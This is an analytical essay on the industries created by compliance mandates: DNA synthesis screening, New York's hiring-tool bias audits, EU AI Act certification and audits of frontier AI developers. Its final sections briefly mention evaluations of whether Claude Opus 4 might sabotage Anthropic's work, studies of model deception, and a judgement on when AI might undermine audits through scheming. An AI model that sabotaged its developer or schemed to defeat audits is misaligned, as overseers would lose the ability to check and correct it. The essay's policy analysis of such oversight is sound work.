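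Free software is a good answer to the cost of screening sequences. Sentinel goes further and says that no supplier in 2026 can credibly call sequence screening too expensive. But it regards customer checks as the real barrier, and the cheap AI-assisted methods for those are newer. Under NSTM-6, a free tool will also be of little use to a certified supplier until NIST verifies it. Small suppliers will have little to fear if NIST promptly verifies SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism. But if it runs short of money and verifies only a few commercial products, the sellers of those products will have a captive market without needing to lobby for it.

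Hovde and colleagues also claim that a universal mandate would add little burden because suppliers to federally funded scientists already had to screen orders. In January 2026, when they wrote this, the old framework was due to be replaced and the new one was nine months away. Their claim will be more accurate once NSTM-6 takes effect.

The same report also promotes the mandate as a way to strengthen American suppliers against cheaper Chinese ones. At the time, only one Chinese company had declared that it met the US framework. Others would have to satisfy American officials or lose American customers. That may be good security policy, since American officials know little about how Chinese suppliers screen orders, but it would also give American suppliers an advantage and could attract support from people who care little about pathogens. If the mandate didn't cover imports, it could instead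 hurt American suppliers by sending their customers to cheaper foreign ones.

### Building an industry to do the screening

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security take the danger of capture more seriously. They warn that large suppliers can cope with regulation more easily and so stand to gain from it. They propose expanding the screening industry, nearly all of which is American, with tax incentives, help with exports and a NIST quality mark. Small suppliers could then buy screening in a competitive market instead of building it themselves.

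The cost example supports Mehta and Hopkins on this point, but their remedy protects small suppliers from large ones by enlarging a different group with an interest in the rule. They model it on medicine testing, where strict federal standards created early demand for outside laboratories and gave American firms a lead abroad. They do not discuss the risk that a similar industry would have customers, exports and jobs to protect, most of which it would lose if the duty ended.

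Other supporters of screening also want the rule to create a market for screening tools. Hovde and colleagues interviewed researchers who hoped to sell new tools but struggled to attract investors while the rules were uncertain, and they think a mandate would send a "demand signal". In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to put the requirement into law so that a change of president would not weaken the incentive to adopt screening. Sentinel expects mandates to create "sustainable demand for screening tools".

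Pierson described interest groups that grew up after a policy and then defended it. With DNA screening, the policy's supporters are planning for the industry in advance. Their stated reason, which is sensible, is that competition among companies will make screening better and cheaper. None of them says the industry should exist to defend the rule, but it could end up doing so.

Some industry experts already work with NIST. Flyangolts, of Aclid, co-wrote a 2025 NIST study comparing screening tools, which Mehta and Hopkins cite as a sign that the methods are maturing. NIST would struggle to write good standards without help from people who build the tools. But it will now also decide which tools pass, so it matters whether the makers of free tools have as much say as the companies that sell them.

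Mehta and Hopkins warn that unless officials can measure what a screening tool detects, mandates "risk becoming compliance exercises without substantive security value". The warning applies to any compliance industry, and a seller could profit from such a mandate. NSTM-6's test orders are the best protection against this, because they show whether a supplier catches the dangerous sequence or ships it.

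### How much protection screening gives

Voluntary screening has clear gaps. Sentinel reports that it had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. People argued about the study's methods, but Sentinel says several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

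Sentinel and the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande also modelled how protection grows with the share of suppliers that screen. Raising the share from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, because a determined buyer can try elsewhere. The benefit rises quickly above 50 or 60%, and Sentinel's target is 80%. Its report compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one in the cities that introduced LoJack, but car theft there fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars had it.

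Sentinel advises against publishing a list of the suppliers that screen because it would show an attacker which ones to avoid. NSTM-6 may create the same problem, since scientists have to know which suppliers are certified before they can buy from them, and anyone else can presumably find out too. Certificates are good for the business of the companies that hold them, but while the duty covers only part of the market, they also make it easier to identify companies that may not screen. A law that covered every supplier would remove most of this problem, which is an argument for S. 3741 that does not depend on anyone's profits.

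Whether screening is worth the money depends on how likely an attack is. A British analysis cited by Sentinel and by Hovde and colleagues found £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. Most of that benefit comes from avoiding rare disasters, whose probability nobody can measure well. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, perhaps because the threat has been small, the other steps are hard, or screening has deterred people. The organisers of the open letter called the evidence on AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed".

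Screening could also become less effective while the danger stays high. Monrad and colleagues (2026) lead Sentinel Bio's work on the subject. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written the day after NSTM-6 came out, they said that screening only gene-length orders was no longer enough because of new laboratory techniques. They added that AI agents might defeat many current screening methods unless developers improved those methods. They are funding better tools and remain optimistic.

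### How the duty could end

In the same article, Monrad and colleagues came closer than anyone else to saying when they would stop supporting screening. They accept that it might become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would adapt their plans "even if that would mean deprioritizing interventions that we have historically championed". They are promising to change Sentinel's own priorities and give no threshold for doing so, but few advocates say even that much about a cause they have just won a victory for. It is easier for Sentinel to say this than it would be for Aclid, because Sentinel does not sell screening.

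Neither Hovde and colleagues nor Mehta and Hopkins propose a condition for ending or loosening the duty. Mehta and Hopkins want the rules to adapt, but mainly to keep up with new threats. S. 3741 describes screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a comprehensive biosecurity strategy, but it has no expiry date and no provision for ending the duty once the strategy exists.

The bill requires the Commerce Department to review its rules at least every two years and to consult experts regularly about which sequences to exempt. Those reviews could loosen the rules, but the bill makes it easier to tighten them, because it creates a fast procedure for adding a sequence to the list of concern and no such procedure for removing one. The department would also have to report to Congress every year on how many suppliers had passed their checks, which would show how widely they complied but not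 whether screening had stopped anyone.

NSTM-6's four-year review would be more useful if the officials conducting it knew how many test orders got through, how many flagged orders turned out to be worrying, and what the checks cost suppliers of different sizes. NIST and the screeners will collect much of this information anyway. The first review is due by November 2030. By then, sellers of verified screening will have spent three years serving customers whom the policy requires to use them.

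## AI audits already written into law: hiring tools in New York and high-risk systems in Europe

Companies that sell DNA screening are still waiting for the new American duty to take effect, but New York City has required a yearly independent bias audit of hiring software since July 2023. Few employers seem to have bought one. The European Union went further by requiring outside certification in its AI Act of 2024, but postponed the requirement before it took effect. Both laws deal with particular uses of AI, which is a separate matter from auditing the companies that build the most capable models.

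### What a bias auditor calculates

New York's Local Law 144 covers machine-learning software that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's decision about whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the outcome, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

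The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), the software passes 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

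American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose software produces a ratio of 0.3 satisfies the law by publishing the number, although the employer may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Missing data can change the result. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, it passed 40 women out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it passed them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published audits that disclosed enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumptions about every group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. The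 law also lets auditors use test data when real data are too scarce, and at least one audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

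The other employers may not have broken the law. The city counts software as "substantially assisting" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore differ on whether the law applies to them, and no outsider can check either claim. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" because it shows neither compliance nor a violation.

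Several auditors said in interviews that some of their clients had bought an audit and hidden it. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate sue, so a lawyer might reasonably consider the city's fine the smaller risk. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, whereas auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. In a larger collection of 116 audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, though each audit contains many ratios and a single low one was enough to count.

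The city has done little to find out more. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waits for complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits local government, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

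The department fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations. It refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about, citing a lack of resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick's collection. Their article ends by inviting employers to get in touch. DLA Piper, a law firm, suggests employers consider hiring outside counsel. Both firms could gain from stricter enforcement, or from employers' fear of it, but their accounts of the comptroller's findings agree.

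### A very small industry

The law brought auditors some work at first. ORCAA, a consultancy that audits AI, reported a significant increase in demand in Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023). But by November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues could find only 44 reports, from 11 auditors, and three firms had produced more than half of them. Although the law requires a new audit every year, only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. The employers behind the other 12 may have stopped using the software, buying audits or publishing them.

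No figures exist for these auditors' total earnings, but prices allow a guess. Bias Audit USA, which sells audits, says an audit of one tool usually starts at $1,500 to $2,000, and complex jobs at large firms commonly reach the low to middle five figures. Over 16 months, the 44 reports would have brought in $88,000 at $2,000 each, or $2.2 million at $50,000 each. Even if employers hid nine audits out of ten, the higher total would be only $22 million, compared with the $400 million or more in fees that accountants could lose under the SEC's 2026 proposal.

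The audit's price probably doesn't deter employers. A single violation that lasted all year could in theory cost $547,500, so a $2,000 audit would be worth it even if the chance of paying that fine were only one in 250. Employers who skip the audit presumably think the chance is even lower, or fear a discrimination lawsuit more than the fine.

Many auditors also sell other products and services. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, several of whom offered training, legal advice or software. Two said that broader consulting paid better than helping with an audit. The interviewees disagreed about whether bias auditors should follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's limits on consulting for audit clients. Some were already preparing clients for other laws.

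The audit firm Eticas has built software to help employers comply. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), its founder, Galdon Clavell, and its lead data scientist, González Sendino, say they want to help other cities and states write similar laws that fix the faults in New York's. Their advice is useful because they know those faults well, but such laws would also bring their company customers.

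A legal duty can create a compliance industry even with little enforcement, but the one in New York is tiny and has more to gain from the next law than from this one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to produce a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer.

### Who fought over the New York law

Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, lobbied for the law. *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Pymetrics already published audits of its tools and that the bill favoured firms that did so. HireVue, a larger vendor, welcomed a law that would hold every vendor to standards HireVue said it had always supported. The theory of raising rivals' costs would predict this support, though both companies may also have believed in audits.

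Civil rights groups, the moral advocates in this case, had pushed the city for years to regulate such software, but some opposed this bill. S.T.O.P.'s *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, which labour groups also signed, asked for a complete moratorium on the tools instead of the audit. When the council passed the bill in November 2021, by 38 votes to 4, S.T.O.P. (2021) urged the mayor to veto it, arguing that a weak audit would encourage more companies to use biased software. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, feared that audits would give vendors a "fig leaf".

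The bill had also become easier on vendors. The 2020 version would have made them test their software before selling it and covered disability and age, according to Vice's *Business Lobby Tries to Weaken Law Regulating Bias in Hiring Algorithms*. The final version put the duty on employers and covered only race, ethnicity and sex.

In November 2022 the Partnership for New York City, an employers' group whose members include IBM and Citi, emailed organizations that had supported the city's hiring-tool law and asked them to back an amendment removing the audit requirement. The Partnership argued that employers could not know how to comply because no accepted standards for such an audit existed. It added that the city council was looking for a sign that the law's original advocates were "ok with the amendments".

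This is unusually direct evidence of what advocates contribute, because a lobby for some of the country's richest companies thought it needed the advocates' consent. The audit requirement survived, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had called the law weak, was among the defenders of audits. Vice's reporting does not establish that the requirement survived because advocates resisted, and the city may have had its own reasons to keep the central part of a new law.

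The argument then turned to the definition of the software. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments the city received in January 2023, including 13 from civil society groups, seven from software developers and four from audit firms. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep it. The audit firms argued for independent audits, while one hiring platform wanted to allow internal ones. At that month's hearing, seven of the ten speakers said the city had interpreted the law too narrowly, according to HR Brew's *NYC’s bill to regulate automated hiring software faces challenges* (2023).

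The city kept both the requirement for an independent auditor and the "substantially assist" test. Audit firms therefore kept their exclusive right to do the audits, but they lost much of the work because most employers can decide that the duty does not apply to them. This may also help the law last, since those employers have little reason to campaign against it.

### Who checks a high-risk system in Europe

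The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, for instance in hiring, lending, education or policing. Others are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must show that it meets requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

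For some systems, the maker needs approval from a "notified body", a testing or certification organisation that a national government has designated for the job. The maker pays for the assessment. The main arrangements, with the start dates before and after the postponement, are these:

| System | Who checks it | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending and education | The maker | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
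| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise generally a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Hiring software that needs an independent audit in New York needs none in Europe. Certifiers would get most of their new business from regulated products, a market where many of them already have customers.

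### The campaign for a delay

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the proposal, the Commission's consultations had found that governments were late in designating regulators and certifiers, and that official standards and guidance were missing. A briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives the same reasons. The case for delay did not rest on AI having become less dangerous, so the dispute can show whether certifiers and advocates could protect a rule's timetable, but not whether they could preserve the rule after the danger it addresses had shrunk.

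The companies that would have to comply organised early. In January, AFME's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) said that the delay should be the highest priority. AFME is a lobby for banks and other financial firms. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, including many of its largest companies, published *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) in February. It wanted lawmakers to settle the dates before debating anything else, and in March its *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) asked for a separate law that could pass quickly. The German industry federation, BDI, also wanted the dates handled separately. It asked for a fixed start date, whereas the Commission's plan tied the start to the arrival of standards.

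### The certifiers and the critics

The clearest statement from a certifier is a position paper by BSI (2026), a British company with a notified body in the Netherlands. BSI wanted any delay to be short, with fixed dates that did not depend on standards. It said that it was already investing in AI expertise and that uncertainty would discourage such investment. It also argued that a delay would leave consumers exposed to risks for longer. The paper is a good example of a practice Yandle and Smith described, in which companies use the advocates' language without involving the advocates.

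BSI may have had another reason, not mentioned in its paper, to object to waiting for standards. The makers of biometric systems would generally have to go to a notified body until there were standards, after which many could check their own work.

BSI's other requests would also have protected or created work for certifiers. It wanted notified bodies to keep testing the data behind AI in regulated products, which the Commission wanted to stop. It opposed moving these products to a part of the Act where notified bodies would have a smaller role. It also asked for a regular role in assessing high-risk systems built on general-purpose models, a role the Commission had left optional. There are public-interest reasons for all of these requests, since biased or incomplete data can make a medical device dangerous and a maker may not look hard for faults in its own data.

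The proposal gave existing notified bodies, including BSI, 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act, and BSI asked for more flexibility. It also wanted officials to check only the new AI skills of certifiers they had already approved for other products. This would avoid duplication and give established certifiers an easier route than newcomers.

Other certifiers raised different problems. Hanane Taidi, who heads their international association, TIC Council, told Euronews (2025) that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. Until they did, she said, certifiers could not be designated and "the system cannot fully function". Her complaint was also one of the Commission's best arguments for a delay. Kloepfel Consulting reports that Germany's TÜV Association, which represents large testing companies, warned of a regulatory vacuum if lawmakers removed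 some high-risk products from the Act.

Consumer advocates objected to the package for other reasons. One critic told Euronews that lawmakers should make compliance easier "instead of cutting down on consumer rights". The certifiers and the critics both wanted to preserve protections, but BSI would accept a short delay and was mostly concerned with who would do the testing. There is no sign that the two groups campaigned together, whereas the American audit firms and pension funds signed joint letters defending section 404(b).

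Consultancies, privacy professionals and AI governance professionals were not prominent on either side. They had less reason to fight than certifiers did, because an adviser can charge for preparing a client whenever the deadline falls, while a certifier has little to sell until the client needs a certificate. Law firms also kept advising, and A&O Shearman told companies that the amendments did not "alter the fundamental compliance architecture" they had to prepare for.

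### What each side got

The certifiers and the critics failed to stop a long delay to the high-risk duties. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to start, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the security consultancy usd. Companies gained another 16 months to comply for sensitive uses and 12 months for regulated products. They had wanted a separate law to pass the delay faster, but had to wait while lawmakers negotiated the other amendments too.

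BSI and BDI both got the fixed dates they had asked for, but BDI wanted them because they would secure the delay. The dates were the latest the Commission's original plan would have allowed, so BSI did not get a short postponement.

This was a poor test of how strong a compliance industry can become, because certifiers did not yet earn a regular income from the AI Act's high-risk rules. BSI, for example, has certified medical devices for more than 30 years and does not depend on the Act. The delay may also have been sensible. Certifiers need government designation before they can approve products, and rushed assessments without agreed standards might have protected nobody.

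The duty to get certified is still law, but a delay can lead to an exemption, as it did for small American companies under section 404(b). Postponing Europe's rules on sensitive uses again would require a new law before 2 December 2027.

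## Outside audits of the largest AI developers

New York's law on hiring software created work for a handful of bias auditors, and the European AI Act has so far created little work for certifiers. A separate market is forming for audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Six technology companies have told the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. An Illinois law will require the largest developers to pay for an annual audit from 2028.

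The danger that prompted these audits has not faded, so nobody can yet test whether the audits would continue without it. But the auditing industry is young enough that lawmakers can still decide how auditors are paid, and researchers have already proposed ways to stop auditors from shaping the rules for their own benefit.

### What an auditor would examine

Most outside checks of advanced AI have been tests of a model. An evaluator might ask a new model for help with a cyberattack and record how useful the answers are. That test cannot show whether the company will release the same version, whether its staff are using a more dangerous model internally, or whether a thief could copy the model from its computers. An auditor would also look into those questions.

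*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need confidential information to do this. To check a claim that safeguards work, an auditor might try a version of the model without them, read incident reports and meeting notes, and interview staff. The paper covers deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as chatbot addiction.

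It also proposes four levels of assurance. The costs are loose guesses, as the paper admits:

| Level | What the auditor does | Rough cost | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems | $300,000 to $600,000 | Yes, the best current practice |
| 2 | Assesses the whole company and sees more confidential material, but could miss a long-running cover-up | $1 million or more | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
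| 3 | Monitors the company for years with almost full access, and would catch most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Very difficult |
| 4 | Would catch even a determined, well-funded deception, such as a small secret training run | Several million dollars a year | No |

Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to examine a model, and sometimes had only days. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a developer's safety culture.

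An audit of an AI company can go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. The paper therefore recommends a thorough review once or twice a year, extra reviews after major changes, and automatic monitoring in between. This schedule makes technical sense, and it would also give auditors regular work, which the firms that filed company ownership reports never had.

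### Where the demand comes from

Only Illinois has created a firm legal duty for the largest AI developers to undergo outside audits. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

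The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are broadly the risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Each year an outside auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.

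The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer also publishes the report, after removing trade secrets and material that could endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact the same kinds of material from their copy.

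*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit relatively modest because it checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. The auditor need not decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Some existing frameworks contain promises that a company can hardly break, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer could therefore pass its audit by promising little, much as an employer in New York can satisfy the hiring law even if the ratio it publishes is bad.

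The White House accord is less demanding still. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire their auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The companies may therefore hire auditors before they have standards to audit. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the work. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

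Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. If it did, and a federal duty displaced the one in Illinois, auditors might lose little, because the Illinois law already lets developers comply by following federal rules, provided those rules require substantially equivalent audits.

Some developers have also invited outside scrutiny that no law required. OpenAI, for example, asked third parties to criticise its risk assessment of its gpt-oss model and showed them unpublished drafts, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each assessment and have a lot of influence over its timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who need to monitor a company continuously could work inside it with the same access as ordinary employees.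 American regulators already use this approach at the most important financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. At an AI developer, it would also need the company's consent unless a law required it.

The EU also creates some demand for outside audits. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, as Brundage and colleagues explain. Signing is voluntary but makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act.

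### Who fought over the Illinois clause

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315. The technology lobby groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that everyone has until 2028 to prepare and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise. Supporters of DNA screening likewise expect that a legal duty to screen will create an industry to do the screening.

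According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the sponsors delayed the scheme's start from 2027 to 2028 in amendments negotiated with Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state agency that will run the scheme. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill then passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

New York's legislature had passed a similar audit clause in its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act, but the clause did not survive months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Support from two leading developers may explain why Illinois's clause survived, though the two states differ in many other ways.

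Opponents were probably not worried about the cost. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that had just reached the law's threshold, and 0.002% of the revenue of one that earned $50 billion. The smaller company's share would be a hundred times larger, but would hardly drive it out of business. Staff time and delays could cost more than the audit fee.

The NYU account names no audit organisation on either side. If auditors did stay out of the fight, the Illinois clause resembles section 404(b), the American rule on auditing companies' internal controls, which accountants began defending only after Congress passed it.

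Companies that sell compliance services responded quickly. Cooley (2026), a law firm, tells developers to start preparing well before 2028 and recommends itself as a "trusted strategic advisor". Airia, a software company, says the obligations will reach much smaller organisations through their contracts with developers, and that these organisations will need software to produce "audit-ready" records. A law that directly covers only a few companies may therefore support a much larger market for compliance services.

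### The organisations that could do the work

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had between 21 and 50 staff in January 2026, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. It has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses free model access and computing credit. Its work depends far more on developers' cooperation than on a law. It reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, and later read an unredacted safety document so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

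Apollo Research, with 15 to 20 staff at the time, specialises in studying whether models deceive people. Transluce, also a non-profit, studies what happens inside models. Brundage and colleagues say that organisations of this kind generally rely on both donations and payments from developers, and work under confidential contracts that often limit what they can publish. Some contracts have kept even the evaluator's identity secret.

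Goodfire is a venture-funded company that also studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic joined other investors in its $50 million funding round in April 2025. The Illinois rule on financial interests would bar Goodfire from doing Anthropic's yearly audit while Anthropic holds a stake in it. Such a rule can exclude some of the few people qualified to do the job.

AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes audits and does not plan to perform them. But *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies, donors and insurers pay for research on the number and quality of audits, which is the kind of work AVERI does.

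The AI Underwriting Company insures AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, and certifies them against its own standard. An insurer has good reason to want accurate audits, because it pays if it misjudges the risk. Brundage and colleagues also want government contracts to require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would bring insurers more business. They think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

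The large accounting firms have little experience of testing AI for catastrophic risks, but they already check companies' information security. Illinois requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy, and an auditor can meet the requirement for technical expertise by employing or contracting with specialists. Brundage and colleagues expect large professional firms to partner with specialist evaluators. In any future dispute, accounting firms would also bring the lobby that has defended section 404(b) for two decades.

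None of these groups could yet support itself on legally required audits. If each of the six companies in the accord paid $1 million a year for a level 2 audit, the auditors would share $6 million. METR and Apollo together may have had as many as 70 staff in January, and at an assumed $200,000 each, those staff would cost $14 million a year. Even if each developer paid $5 million, the total would be $30 million, less than a tenth of the fees that accountants could lose under the SEC's 2026 proposal.

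### Living on a rule or living on a danger

In Yandle's theory, one group makes money from a rule and another believes in it. Many AI evaluators belong to both groups. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for uses such as health and defence. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. They also include people with no audits to sell, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the think tanks behind the open letter on DNA screening. Its authors contributed to different sections and do not necessarily endorse the whole paper.

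An evaluator funded by donations has different interests from an ordinary compliance firm. If experts came to think that AI was much less dangerous than they had feared, a firm that did Illinois audits would keep its income until the state repealed the law. The evaluator could lose its income at the next round of grants, even if the law stayed in force. It would therefore have less reason than the firm to defend the audit requirement and more reason to keep people worried about AI.

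Evaluators produce much of the evidence on how dangerous AI is, so a donor deciding whether to stop funding an evaluator might have to rely partly on that evaluator's own results. University biosafety officers have no such influence over whether people fear a virus.

There is little sign so far that evaluators exaggerate the dangers. Brundage and colleagues cite METR's analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to support their view that AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to undermine audits through sophisticated scheming. The analysis made one danger look less immediate, though it gave donors little reason to stop giving.

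Evaluators also have a reason to understate dangers. Developers decide who can test their next model, so an evaluator may soften a critical finding to keep its access. This incentive and the donors' influence do not necessarily cancel out.

### Safeguards for a new profession

Most of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to stop auditors from going easy on developers. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit. Staff who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on matters involving their former employer, and audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

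Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, the fees from one client are usually limited to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total. An auditor that worked equally for all six companies in the accord, and for nobody else, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. Brundage and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest the limit may need to be higher. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients could easily meet a strict limit, so a rule meant to protect independence could let incumbents from another industry take over the market.

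A more radical change would be to stop developers from paying their own auditors. The money could come from insurers, the businesses that use AI, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. The paper called for progress on this by the end of 2026, but in July Illinois adopted the usual arrangement, in which the developer pays.

An insurer that paid for audits would have reason to stop if they did not help it predict claims, though less reason if it also sold the certificates. A levy would do more to prevent leniency, but it could keep useless audits going because auditors would be paid whether or not anyone found their reports helpful. The evidence on all these alternatives is thin, and the paper does not choose between them.

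Other proposals would strengthen auditors as an interest group. The paper proposes a multi-tier accreditation programme, under which some work, such as government contracts, could be reserved for accredited organisations. Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent auditors, but it would also give those auditors a privilege to protect. The paper partly avoids this by letting people without accreditation do limited technical work. It also proposes training academics as part-time auditors, who would have less to lose if the audits ended because they would have other salaries.

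The paper recommends some legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small evaluator could not survive a lawsuit from a huge developer and might refuse the riskiest jobs. It also warns against protecting auditors and developers so well that neither is liable for harm. That warning matters because an auditor that nobody can sue has less to fear from doing poor work.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, like the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the United States. It would set standards, inspect audits and punish bad auditors. They recognize that either the AI industry or "the auditing industry itself" might capture it, and ask for "significant representation from outside both sectors" on its board. That need not mean a majority, whereas Congress allowed only two of the PCAOB's five board members to be accountants. The new body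 would also have several sources of funding, and several governments could appoint and remove board members.

Outsiders on the board that inspects auditors might well prevent auditors from writing rules that suit themselves. But the outsiders would be less reliable judges of whether the audits should continue, because the board would have no work if the audits ended.

### Licensed regulators and public inspectors

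*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes giving private firms more power than auditors have. A government would set outcomes, such as a low accident rate for driverless cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. The private regulators would compete, and the government would audit them. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably have to hire one of these regulators.

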